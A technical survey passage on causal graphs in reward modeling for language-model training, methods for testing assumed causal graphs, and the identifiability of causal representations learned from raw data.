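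Length also still gives some information about which response was chosen in the final training set. Of the new pairs, this set includes only those on which an ordinary reward model was clearly wrong or unsure, a restriction made to save computation. In the original data, the chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of pairs. In the final set, chosen responses are slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

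### What "causal" means in the code

Later methods use similar graphs but define the causal variable quite differently. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) divide the properties of an answer into causal attributes, such as factuality, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. In their graph, the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. In practice, the causal attributes are five criteria that the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists when asked what matters in judging answers to a particular question.

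Their method, called CROME, then has Gemini rewrite answers. It improves a rejected answer on one attribute, or worsens a chosen one, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Other training pairs put two answers under an unrelated question and count as ties. The objective is the usual preference loss plus a penalty for scoring tied answers differently:

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse) − ½ [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

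Here r is the reward, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. The second part is smallest when r₁ = r₂.

In a worked example from Srivastava and colleagues, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the language model's five causal attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Yet format and length are their standard examples of spurious attributes. Format plausibly matters here because the user asked for a table, but this means the same attribute can be causal for one question and spurious for another, depending on the language model's output.

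In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present CausalRM, a method that converts the network's final internal state into a "causal" list of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" list of 512. Their graph has arrows from both lists to the reward. To cut the arrow from the non-causal list, they compute the reward from the 128 numbers alone.

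The training objective has four parts:

- a preference loss, which makes the 128 numbers predict the rater's choice;
- a penalty on the amount of information in each list;
- a reconstruction loss, which requires the two lists together to preserve the original state;
- an adversary that tries to predict the rater's choice from the 512 numbers, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.

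This objective sorts information by whether it predicts the label, not by whether it should affect the reward. If raters chose the longer response 60% of the time, including length among the 128 numbers would improve the preference loss, while including it among the 512 would help the adversary. Both effects favor putting length in the list called causal. Yang and colleagues prove that the true causal factor can be recovered, but their theorem assumes data from several environments in which the spurious features vary. Their training procedure uses one preference dataset and no information about environments.

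In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a causal graph in which a response arises from the user's intent W, contained in the prompt, and an artifact Z that is independent of W. They want the reward to depend more strongly on W. To measure intent, their method, CARP, uses a simple decoder to predict another language model's numerical representation of the prompt from a summary of the response. The squared error of this prediction is the response's score s, and a low s means that the response closely reflects the prompt. They train the decoder on four different responses to each prompt, so that differences in style should average out.

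The reward model then minimises

−log σ((r_chosen − r_rejected) + k(s_chosen − s_rejected))

Lu and colleagues show that the result is the ordinary reward minus k times s. They therefore add the stronger arrow from intent to reward by hand, with k set to 64,000 for their larger model.

Lu and colleagues' data bear on whether raters care about intent as measured by s. If they do, chosen responses should usually have a lower s than rejected ones. In a sample of 300 pairs, this was true of 48.7%, no better than chance. In the 70,000 training pairs, the chosen responses had slightly lower scores, but the two distributions were nearly the same. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that s supplies information the human labels lack, but it could just as well mean that s doesn't measure what raters were judging.

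The safety results are more direct evidence against the graph. When a user asks for something harmful, the better response is often a refusal, which departs from the user's intent. Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2% with the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% with the smaller one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and switch off the extra term for pairs whose chosen response has a much higher s than the rejected one.

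### The gains and their sources

Three of the methods have results on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The table's results are for Gemma-2 9B, except those from Yang and colleagues, who used 7B Qwen2.5 models. The training data also differ, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What plays the causal part | Accuracy, ordinary → new reward model | What the researchers changed directly in a test |
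|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Whatever marks a response as belonging to its prompt | RewardBench 80.6% → 84.2% | A stock opening phrase; an emoji |
| CROME | Five attributes named by a language model | RewardBench 81.2% → 87.8% | Wording, punctuation, irrelevant additions |
| CausalRM | 128 numbers computed from the network's state | Maths 67.9% → 70.1%; dialogue 70.6% → 72.3% | A stock opening phrase; the final answer |
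| CARP | How well the prompt can be recovered from the response | RewardBench 83.2% → 86.8% | Length; drift off the topic |

Some losses don't show in the averages. RRM gained 14 points on difficult chat questions but lost 4 on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect mathematics and coding less.

They also used their reward models to train a language model, and a judge compared its responses with GPT-4's on the AlpacaEval-2 test. The win rate corrected for length rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, but the uncorrected rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. The correction estimates how often the model would win if length played no part. Most of the larger gain therefore depends on the same assumption as the missing arrow in the causal graph, that length should not count. The correction is reasonable if that assumption is right, but the gain is not evidence for it.

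Each method also makes changes unrelated to its graph. CROME adds many answers written by Gemini, and a reward model might improve simply by learning from a stronger model's answers. Srivastava and colleagues checked this by using the weaker Gemma-3 27B instead. Accuracy was 85.2%, still above the 82.5% they measured for RRM, and they suggest that the method's strength comes from its causal approach. But Gemma-3 27B is three times the size of the reward model trained on its answers, and they also used it, as they had used Gemini, to select which attributes to treat as causal.

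The tie pairs are the part of RRM that most directly applies the idea that responses should get no credit for features unrelated to the prompt. Removing them lowered the length-corrected win rate by less than a point and raised the score on another test, MT-Bench, from 8.31 to 8.44.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the responses directly. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added it at random to new responses and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or of 64. The ordinary reward model picked responses with the phrase more often than RRM did, and a similar experiment with an emoji gave the same result. RRM could have failed these tests, so its reduced sensitivity to these two artifacts is tested structure. This is structure in the reward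 model, however, and the experiments did not test raters.

Yang and colleagues made the same phrase a much stronger clue by adding it to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. Compared with training on clean data, the ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy, while CausalRM lost only 1.7. This result is impressive but puzzling, because the phrase predicted the label in training, so the objective favours putting it in the causal list.

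The limit on information may explain much of the improvement. On the altered test, the ordinary model reached 59.2% and CausalRM reached 70.6%. A version with the same kind of limit but a single list, not divided into causal and non-causal parts, reached 66.8%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore did not require the causal division.

Yang and colleagues' test of length is weaker. They sorted existing correct solutions by length, without changing the length of any, and found that CausalRM's average reward hardly varied between the groups. But longer solutions may belong to harder problems or contain clumsier reasoning, in which case a good reward model might well score them differently.

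The CausalRM paper's best experiment changes only the final answer of a mathematical solution. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one lowered CausalRM's reward in 86.1% of cases and the ordinary model's in 65.0%. Correcting a wrong answer raised the reward in 86.6% and 63.7% of cases, respectively. This tests an arrow that should be in the causal graph, from correctness to reward. Padding the same solutions without changing their content would test an arrow that should be absent, from length to reward.

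Lu and colleagues tested whether reward models favor longer responses. A language model that lengthens a response may also make it more formal or strip out its formatting, so comparing the result with the original would not isolate the effect of length. They therefore had each lengthened response shortened again and compared those two versions, since both had been through the rewriting model. This technique comes from an earlier method called RATE. A reward model indifferent to length would prefer each version half the time. The ordinary model split 24.6% to 75.4%, and CARP split 48% to 52%. CARP also preferred a lengthened response that stayed on topic to one that drifted off it in 64.2% of cases, compared with 50% for the ordinary model. These figures cover only questions about general helpfulness.

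reWordBench tests CROME on a broader set of changes to prompts and responses. These are meant to preserve meaning, and include paraphrasing and putting spaces around punctuation. CROME was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Much of this lead reflects CROME's higher accuracy on unaltered text. Relative to each model's accuracy on unaltered text, CROME's accuracy fell by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%.

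### Experiments that would test the graphs

All four groups took their preference labels from existing datasets, in which nobody had controlled response length. To find out whether length affects raters, researchers could take pairs of responses to the same prompt and pad one at random with words that add no content. If length has no effect, the padded response should win half the time, regardless of the quality of the original responses. With 1,000 comparisons the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a win rate of 55% would be clear evidence of an arrow from length to preference.

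A rate near 50% would suggest that chosen responses tend to be longer because they contain more useful content. A clearly higher rate would mean that a reward model that ignores length departs from its raters' preferences, and its designers would need to justify that. The effect might also depend on the prompt, since raters might like length in a tutorial and dislike it in a yes-or-no answer. In that case, length would not be a "context-free" artifact, and the division between S and A would be in the wrong place.

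A wrong-graph control for CROME would have the same language model rewrite the same number of answers, but along attributes taken from other questions' lists. RRM needs a different control, because its borrowed responses may help just by training the reward model to use the prompt. Researchers could borrow only responses that are shorter than the prompt's own, which would still train the model on relevance but leave length as a clue. Shuffling attributes isn't possible for CausalRM, because nobody assigns them to either list in advance.

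Any experiment with rewritten text also depends on how well the rewriting isolates one attribute. Srivastava and colleagues concede that perfect isolation is hard to achieve, and they have a language model check each edit. In their global-warming example, two edits passed this check even though each affected a second attribute. One edit, meant to make the answer less clear, deleted the explanation of how greenhouse gases warm the planet, which they count towards completeness. The other, meant to make the answer less concise, added a false account of why clearing forests causes warming, which made it less accurate. A stricter check would have people rate every attribute before and after each edit, without knowing which one the edit was meant to change.

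The paper's theoretical result also assumes clean edits. It shows that training on edited answers can recover the true weights of the causal attributes, provided that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. Yet the paper's justification for the tie pairs is that spurious attributes do change along with causal ones.

### The graph as a design guide

Defenders of these methods can reply that the graph was never meant to describe raters. A designer may decide that a reward model should ignore length, leave the length arrow out of the graph, and judge the method by how well it works. Similarly, an orchestra that wants judges to ignore players' looks can hold auditions behind a screen without first proving that looks have no influence.

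This is a good defence of the methods, and it fits what Liu and colleagues say about desired behaviour. It is also consistent with the findings that the training procedures raised average accuracy on the benchmarks and that the reward models became less sensitive to the particular phrases, edits and rewrites that the researchers tried. But anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that a method has found the "true causal drivers" of human preference, as Srivastava and colleagues describe their target. It also gives no reason to be confident about artifacts that nobody has tried, and providing that confidence was the reason for using a graph instead of a list.

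A causal graph can also be a poor guide to design. Liu and colleagues note that some features should count whatever the prompt is, with safety as their main example. Under their rules, an unsafe response to the prompt would beat a safe one borrowed from another prompt, and a safe and an unsafe borrowed response would tie. They suggest filtering out such cases in future work.

The most relevant result for a reward model is whether a language model trained on its rewards improves. Mathematics allows a direct check because the final answers are right or wrong. Yang and colleagues found that predicted reward and true accuracy kept moving together during training with CausalRM, while accuracy deteriorated to varying degrees with the other reward models. The language model trained with CausalRM ended at 74.0% on the familiar benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model. GoalRM,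 a rival that learns to tell good responses from bad by contrasting them and does not start from a causal graph, reached 72.5%.

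## How can an assumed causal graph be tested?

To test a causal graph, a researcher has to identify something the graph rules out and check whether it occurs. Some graphs rule out patterns in observational data, so a researcher can test them without an experiment. Interventions can refute more of a graph's claims, including the direction of an arrow. But the researcher must first decide which actions count as interventions on which variables, and under one natural way of deciding, no intervention can refute a graph that fits the observational data.

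### Independences in ordinary data

If X affects Z only through Y (X → Y → Z), then X and Z are independent given Y, meaning that once we know Y, we learn nothing more about Z from X. The same is true if Y is a common cause of X and Z (X ← Y → Z). If X and Z both cause Y (X → Y ← Z), they are independent but usually become dependent once we know Y. For example, flat batteries and empty tanks may be unrelated, but if a car won't start and its tank is full, a flat battery becomes more likely.

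If the relationships are linear, with a correlation of 0.6 between X and Y and 0.5 between Y and Z, the chain X → Y → Z implies a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 between X and Z. The graph X → Y ← Z implies a correlation of zero between X and Z, so a measured correlation of 0.3 would refute it. That measurement would fit the chain, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the common cause X ← Y → Z equally well, and no independence test can distinguish these three graphs. *Cross-validating causal discovery via leave-one-variable-out* uses a similar idea in a test that needs no experiment. It withholds the data on how two variables are related and checks whether a causal model learned from the remaining data can predict the relationship.

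A causal graph implies that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of all the other variables it doesn't affect. These independences come from the graph's missing arrows and can be tested against data. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, such as the two-variable graph A → B, implies no independences, so it can't fail such a test.

Hidden variables remove further predictions. If an unmeasured variable affects both Y and Z in the chain, X and Z are no longer independent given Y, because once Y is known, X carries information about the hidden variable. A researcher whose chain fails the test can therefore keep the chain by adding a hidden cause. Some graphs also have an unmeasured variable at their centre, such as the visual context in *CIGPose* or the contextual signal in *RRM*, and researchers cannot check the independences that involve it.

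### Comparing a graph with shuffled versions of itself

Even a correct graph will seem to fail some independence tests. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* that no general test of conditional independence has a guaranteed error rate for every kind of data. In some of their simulations, up to 20% of the independences implied by the true graph appeared to be violated, even after standard corrections for running many tests. A report that data violated, say, a fifth of a graph's implied independences is therefore hard to interpret.

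Eulig and colleagues shuffle the labels on the graph's nodes many times and count how many of each shuffled graph's implied independences the data violate. Shuffling preserves the graph's shape, so each version implies the same number of independences, conditional on the same numbers of variables. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs with no more violations than the original. If it is below a chosen threshold, such as 5%, the original fits the data significantly better than chance. This test is similar to the wrong-graph control for predictive gains, but it compares violations instead of accuracy.

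The first step is to check whether the graph is falsifiable, by calculating what share of the shuffled graphs belong to the original's equivalence class. The chain X → Y → Z has six possible labellings, and the two with Y in the middle imply the same independence. Even if that independence holds, a third of the labellings fit the data as well as the original, so the test can't distinguish the chain from a random labelling at the 5% level. The share is 2 in 24, or about 8%, for a chain of four variables, and 2 in 120, or under 2%, for a chain of five. A simple chain therefore needs at least five variables for the test to be informative at that level.

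On simulated data with 10 to 30 variables and 1,000 observations, the true graph did better than the shuffled graphs at the 1% significance level in every configuration. Eulig and colleagues also simulated experts with partial knowledge. On average, these experts were not significantly better than chance if they knew the arrows among 60% of the variables or fewer and guessed the rest, or if they made at least 1.5 times as many errors as the true graph has arrows.

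They then used three real datasets, each with an accepted graph. The first records 11 proteins and lipids in 853 human immune cells, the second six attributes of 398 car models, and the third delays in a web application made up of many small services. The third dataset's graph came from the software, since a slow service should delay any service that calls it.

| Dataset | Implied independences that failed | Shuffled graphs that did as well as the accepted one |
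|---|---|---|
| Immune cells | 8% | 3.1% |
| Cars | 50% | almost none |
| Web application | 22% | almost none |

All three accepted graphs beat chance at the 5% level, although even the best had a violation rate above the 5% that ideal tests would produce by accident. The simulated experts did worse here than on the simulated data. On average, they failed to beat chance if they knew the arrows among at most 80% of the variables, or if they made at least half as many errors as there were true arrows.

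Some *causal discovery* algorithms, which infer causal graphs from data, also did poorly on the immune-cell data. The graphs from NOTEARS and CAM were not significantly better than shuffled ones, though those from LiNGAM were. On simulated data, all three algorithms did better than chance on average. Passing the test is weaker evidence for an algorithm's graph than for an expert's, because many algorithms already choose their arrows to fit the independences in the data.

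Eulig and colleagues acknowledge that beating chance may seem a low bar, and the accepted graph for the car data passed even though the data violated half of its implied independences. A graph can beat nearly all of its shuffled versions and still have several wrong arrows. Eulig and colleagues also call a graph "falsified" if it could have beaten chance but did not. That term is too strong because the true graph can fail in this way when data are scarce, as it did on average in some simulations with ten variables and ten observations.

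### Predicting interventions that nobody has used

Experiments can distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences. Researchers build or fit a causal model using some of the data, predict the result of an intervention left out of that data, and compare the prediction with what happens. Predictions of no effect are the clearest test of the graph itself. If A causes B, setting B should not change A, whatever the strength or shape of the relationship. A prediction about the size of an effect also depends on the fitted equations, so an error may come from the equations rather than the arrows. A correct prediction doesn't rule out every other graph. For example, if setting B doesn't change A, A may cause B, or a hidden common cause may affect both.

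*Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* describes CausalBench, a benchmark that uses held-out interventions from large experiments that perturb genes in single cells. In the benchmark's first evaluation, established methods that learned from interventions did no better than methods that used only observations, contrary to expectations from simulated data. Methods from a later community challenge used the interventions more effectively and performed substantially better. The paper recommends treating biological networks as candidate causal structures until interventions have validated them, and calls causal language without rigorous evidence "causal-washing".

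Researchers can also test whether a graph is useful for choosing an intervention. *CAMO* (2026) proposes such a test for causal graphs of simulated groups of language-model agents, where nobody knows the true graph. The researchers first fix a list of 12 changes to the simulation, each affecting one mechanism. Many are placebos that should have little or no effect. They run every change with several random seeds to see which significantly alter the outcome, then check whether the learned graph ranks those above the placebos. The graph's makers don't see these results. If three of the 12 changes have a significant effect, a random ranking has a one in four chance of putting one of them first, so a correct top choice alone is weak evidence that the graph is useful. A graph could also rank the changes well while being wrong about the steps between each change and the outcome.

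### Negative controls and sensitivity analysis

Researchers often can't test an assumed causal graph by experiment. They can instead look for a *negative control*, a case in which the relationship they are studying can't exist. If their method still finds that relationship, something other than the supposed cause must be responsible.

In the job-training example, researchers could compare the earnings of participants and non-participants in the year before the programme. The programme can't have affected those earnings. If participants had already earned more than non-participants with the same recorded motivation and schooling, the recorded variables do not cover all the confounding, and a graph without a hidden confounder is wrong. *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) builds its controls by transplanting data between patients. It gives each patient another patient's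 record of a given type of medical action, shifted to fit the new patient's timeline. A link between one patient's treatment and another's later events can't be causal, so the method subtracts the average link found in eight such transplants from the link in the real data.

A negative control relies on its own causal assumptions. For example, past earnings reveal hidden motivation only if motivation also affected those earnings. *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)* (2022) simulates a method that uses pairs of negative controls to correct for hidden confounding. When the pairs were chosen at random, the estimates remained substantially biased, because the chance of picking a pair that satisfied the method's assumptions was only 50% under a simple graph and 34% under a more complex one.

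*Sensitivity analysis* measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose that, after adjustment, employment is 10 percentage points higher among participants in the job-training programme. A hidden trait that raises the chance of employment by 20 points could account for the whole gap if it were 50 points more common among participants, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Readers can then judge whether a missing influence that large is plausible, though the calculation can't refute the graph.

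### Simulated data

Researchers who simulate data know the true causal graph and can calculate the result of any intervention. They can also calculate counterfactuals, which no real dataset contains. In the position paper *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) argue that experiments on simulated data are essential. They object that researchers tend to design simulations that suit their own method, keep the mechanisms simple and satisfy every assumption the method needs.

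Simulations fitted to real data don't avoid this problem. Poinsot and colleagues examined RealCause, a popular tool that trains a generative model on real data and uses it to produce datasets with a known treatment effect. On one dataset, where the true average effect was 4.02, the tool's makers had reported an error of 0.17. Repeating the run with 20 random seeds gave a mean error of 0.38 and a worst case of 1.77. With the seed fixed and 100 versions of the dataset, the mean error was 0.95 and the worst was 9.45. A method under test could also rank best with one seed and among the worst with another.

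Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025), in *CausalProfiler*, offer an alternative to testing methods on a few hand-picked datasets. The researcher specifies a class of causal models, and the program randomly draws many models from it. The researcher can choose to include models that violate a method's assumptions. Panayiotou and colleagues say this can't replace real data.

Methods can also score well on simulated benchmarks by exploiting how the data were generated. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) show that in typical simulations of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs, or causal graphs without loops), variance increases along the causal order because each variable adds its own noise to what it inherits from its causes. In the example from the first section, A has variance 1 and its effect B has variance 2, so guessing that the less variable one is the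 cause gives the right answer. But recording B in units twice as large reduces its variance to 0.5 and reverses the guess, although the causal relationship is unchanged.

In the linear simulations that Reisach and colleagues studied, variance increased along more than 94% of causal paths on average. They wrote a simple program that sorts the variables by variance, then uses ordinary regression to decide which earlier variables affect each later one. It performed as well as leading algorithms, including NOTEARS. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS and a similar algorithm recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. Rescaling only partly solves the problem, since the covariances can still reveal the causal order.

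A random graph is a useful baseline here too, as Petersen (2025) argues in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* Suppose 8 of 10 pairs of variables are truly connected. Someone who picks 8 pairs at random will, on average, be right about 80% of them and find 80% of the connections, which would look impressive in a table of results. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) follows Petersen's advice and compares the errors in each graph its algorithm produces with those in a random graph that has the same number of arrows. The algorithm did substantially better across the settings tested.

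Results on one kind of simulation may not carry over to another. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared causal discovery methods on 1,200 simulated systems, some generated at random and others based on everyday processes or scientific formulas. The methods' rankings changed substantially between these groups and again on real data. Some newer methods are pretrained on large collections of simulated systems, so they may also score well because the test resembles their training data. To limit this, *CausalArena* withholds half of its systems for later releases.

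Success on simulated data is evidence about a method, but it doesn't show that a graph the method produces from hospital records is correct, or that a graph drawn by hand is. A few physical devices, including an optical experiment, have a known causal structure because somebody built them. For most real systems, the graph has to be tested by intervening on the system.

### When does an action count as an intervention?

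Interventions are a less clean test of a causal graph than they seem, because someone first has to decide that an intervention has taken place. Jørgensen and colleagues show this difficulty in a dialogue about two variables, A and B, in which Omar has the data and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1.

Omar's first attempt changes both variables but does not fix B at 5, so Sofia asks him to try again. On his second, B is always 5 but A is always 1, and Sofia objects that he has also intervened on A. On his third, B is 5 and A is distributed as before, and Sofia concludes that she was right.

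Sofia's prediction could not have failed, because she accepts an action as an intervention on B only if it leaves A unchanged, which is what she predicted. If B really caused A, a clean intervention that set B to 5 would give A a mean of 2.5. Sofia would then say, as she did the second time, that Omar had also intervened on A.

Sofia's rule sounds like the textbook definition of an intervention. An action counts as an intervention on a variable if it sets that variable as intended, leaves the rules for all other variables unchanged and creates no new dependencies. These rules come from the model being tested. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this definition, an action counts as a given intervention exactly when its result matches the model's prediction for that intervention. Every causal model that fits the observational data, including models whose arrows point the opposite way,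 therefore passes every experiment.

They also prove that four reasonable requirements lead back to this circular rule:

- If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action can't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
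- An action that creates dependences the graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

Suppose an action counts as some intervention. By the last requirement, the action's result is compatible with the graph, so the model must allow some intervention with exactly that result, perhaps a complicated one that changes the rule for every variable. The action counts as this intervention too, and considering it doesn't stop the action from counting as the original one. Since one action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results, the model's prediction for the original intervention must also have been correct. Any rule that lets a model fail must therefore violate at least one of the requirements.

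### Rules that let a model fail

One option is to accept only *perfect* interventions, which set a variable regardless of its causes. This gives up the first requirement, because an action that only changes how a variable responds to its causes no longer counts, even if its result matches a prediction. Another option is to count any action that sets B as an intervention on B, whatever else it changes. This gives up the second requirement, because one action can then count as several different interventions.

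Applying these rules to the dialogue shows their drawbacks. The last row is the case where B causes A and Omar sets B without directly changing anything else.

| Result of the action | Circular rule | Perfect interventions only | Any action that sets the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has mean 2 and variance 4; B has mean 0 and variance 7 | A → B survives | A → B refuted | A → B refuted |
| A is 1 and B is 5 | A → B survives | A → B survives | A → B refuted |
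| A is unchanged and B is 5 | A → B survives | A → B survives | A → B survives |
| A has mean 2.5 and variance 0.5; B is 5 | A → B survives | A → B survives | A → B refuted |

In the first three rows A → B is true, so each refutation is a mistake. In the first row, for example, the perfect rule counts Omar's clumsy action as an intervention on A alone, so Sofia's model predicts a mean of 2 for B, but the mean is 0. The graph is wrong only in the last row, where only the most permissive rule refutes it. The perfect rule counts that result as an intervention on both variables, which is compatible with Sofia's model. Making models easier to refute also makes it easier for a careless experiment to refute a true model.

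A causal model can fail a test because one of its variables combines quantities with different effects. Jørgensen and colleagues give a simplified example in which each unit of LDL cholesterol raises a heart-disease score by 2 and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A model that uses only total cholesterol fits the observational data and predicts that one more unit of the total raises the score by 0.5. Adding a unit of LDL actually raises it by 2, which counts against the model under the perfect rule. Under the circular rule, only actions that raise LDL and HDL equally count as interventions on total cholesterol. Those actions raise the score by 0.5 per unit, so the model passes, but its prediction doesn't help a doctor whose drug affects only LDL.

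A third option is to count only the simplest action that brings about the change. If people in a study of smoking also start exercising hard to protect their hearts, the study doesn't show the effect of smoking alone. This matches common sense, but someone has to define "simplest" without using the model. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a person who can go to any of three places on the left. The nearest has a penalty and the other two have rewards. The model predicts that going left brings a reward two times in three. If the simplest way to go left is to pick a place at random, the prediction is correct. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the person always gets the penalty and the model is refuted.

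Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, describe a box with a row of dials and a row of knobs. Someone who knows the wiring may be able to say which knob acts on which dial, but someone who sees only the dials can't tell whether a knob moves two dials directly or moves one that then affects the other. They propose declaring certain actions elementary first, then defining the causal graph so that each elementary action changes the mechanism of only one variable. The graph can then be wrong about what happens when someone combines the actions. Because it describes how the system responds to a particular set of knobs, a person with different knobs might need a different graph.

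Researchers should fix which actions count as which interventions before they see the outcome, and justify the choice with evidence other than the outcome. *CAMO* does the first of these by fixing its list of changes in advance. In the experiment on whether raters prefer longer responses, researchers would repeat Sofia's mistake if they padded some responses, found that raters preferred them, and only then decided that the padding must have improved the content too. To avoid this, they should have other people check the padded text for added content before any rater sees it.

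This matters more where no settled experimental practice exists. Jørgensen and colleagues mention making a language model more honest, which developers might attempt through several different training procedures. Researchers have not agreed whether these procedures are the same intervention, or which of the model's other traits they may change. Even with the rule fixed in advance, a failed prediction could mean that the graph is wrong or that the action was not the intervention the researchers took it for. They can then look for independent evidence about the action, such as whether the padding added no content, and repeat the experiment with a cleaner action.

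## Can machine learning recover the causes behind raw data?

Researchers need measurements of a causal graph's variables to test the graph, but raw data often don't include these measurements. In causal representation learning, researchers try to infer the hidden variables and the graph among them from the raw data.

A mixing function f turns the hidden variables Z₁ to Z_d into the data, X = f(Z), and researchers see only X. They want to learn an *encoder*, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers corresponding one to one with the hidden variables, and to find the causal arrows between those variables.

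Theorems show that recovering the causes behind raw data is impossible in general but possible under several sets of extra assumptions. Researchers have reported good results on simulated data that fit those assumptions. Three leading methods mostly failed when tested on a simple physical device with known causes.

### Why a good fit is not enough

An *autoencoder* is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Even if the rebuilt images are perfect, the latent variables may not be the causes of the image. If we scramble the latent variables with any invertible function and have the decoder unscramble them before rebuilding the image, every rebuilt image stays the same, so we can't use image quality to determine which version has the right variables.

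A *variational autoencoder* adds a requirement that the latent variables follow a chosen distribution, usually independent normal variables. This excludes many scramblings, but not all of them. Suppose that photographs of a cup differ only in the brightness of the lamp, Z₁, and the horizontal position of the cup, Z₂. Both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. Now rotate them by 45 degrees (and flip one axis):

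U₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2
U₂ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so U₁ and U₂ have the same distribution as Z₁ and Z₂. A decoder can recover the brightness as (U₁ + U₂)/√2 and the position as (U₁ − U₂)/√2, then generate the same photographs with the same frequencies. Raising U₁ by 1 increases both the lamp's brightness and the cup's position by 0.71, but no one could tell from the photographs alone, however many there were, that U₁ is a blend of the two.

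The graph's arrows can disappear in the same way. In the example from the first section, A causes B through the rule B := A + noise. If A and B are hidden, a rival model can use the noise in A and the noise in B as its two latent variables. These noise terms are independent, so the rival model's graph has no arrows, and its decoder does the addition that the arrow represented.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that the problem extends beyond normal variables. For two or more independent hidden variables with any probability density, infinitely many invertible functions leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. An algorithm given only the data can't distinguish the original variables from the new ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised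 Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that more data would not help, because the theorem holds even with infinite data.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data. Real data may have structure that a training method happens to exploit, so Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images with known factors such as shape, size and position. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without labels for the true factors.

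### Is a latent variable a cause?

Papers on autoencoders sometimes describe the latent variables as the causes of the image. Taken literally, this gets the order of events wrong. In a photograph of a cup, light from a lamp bounced off the cup and reached the camera, and the encoder computed the latent variables afterwards. Changing a latent variable alters the rebuilt image but not the photograph or the lamp. Nothing in the mathematics of a variational autoencoder makes its latent variables refer to anything outside the model. This is easier to see in diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step, because the noise clearly did not cause the training photographs.

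If a latent variable stands for the position and velocity of a moving object, it seems pedantic to deny that it represents a cause of the video. Position and velocity also predict where the object will be next, which can't be predicted from a single frame because a frame doesn't show velocity.

The reply is right about the object, but it applies to the learned number only if that number tracks the object's position. In the cup example, U₁ affects the decoder's output just as Z₁ does. Every decoder's latent variables "cause" its output, so we learn nothing about the world from that fact. A useful test would check whether the latent variable tracks one particular thing that affects the data.

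It may also be unclear which set of variables to look for. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give the example of a current through a resistor. Temperature, resistance, current and voltage are all real, measurable quantities. But temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current fix the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A method that returns all four and a method that returns only temperature and current could both be correct. Which is more useful depends on the task and can't be determined from the data.

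### Recovery from interventions

Researchers can get around the impossibility theorem by adding information. Even then, some ambiguity remains because hidden variables come without names or units. A method may list position before brightness, or record brightness on a different scale, and no data could show that either choice is wrong. The best result usually possible is to recover the variables up to order and scale.

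Data from interventions can achieve this. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, prove that it is enough if

- the hidden variables follow a linear structural causal model with normal noise;
- the mixing function is differentiable and never gives the same data for two different settings of the hidden variables;
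- for every hidden variable, there is a dataset from an intervention on that variable alone;
- every intervention is perfect, meaning that it cuts the variable off from its causes.

Researchers must know which dataset came from the undisturbed system, but they don't need to know which variable each intervention changed. The theorem then guarantees that they can recover the hidden variables and the whole graph, up to the variables' scale and the order in which they are listed.

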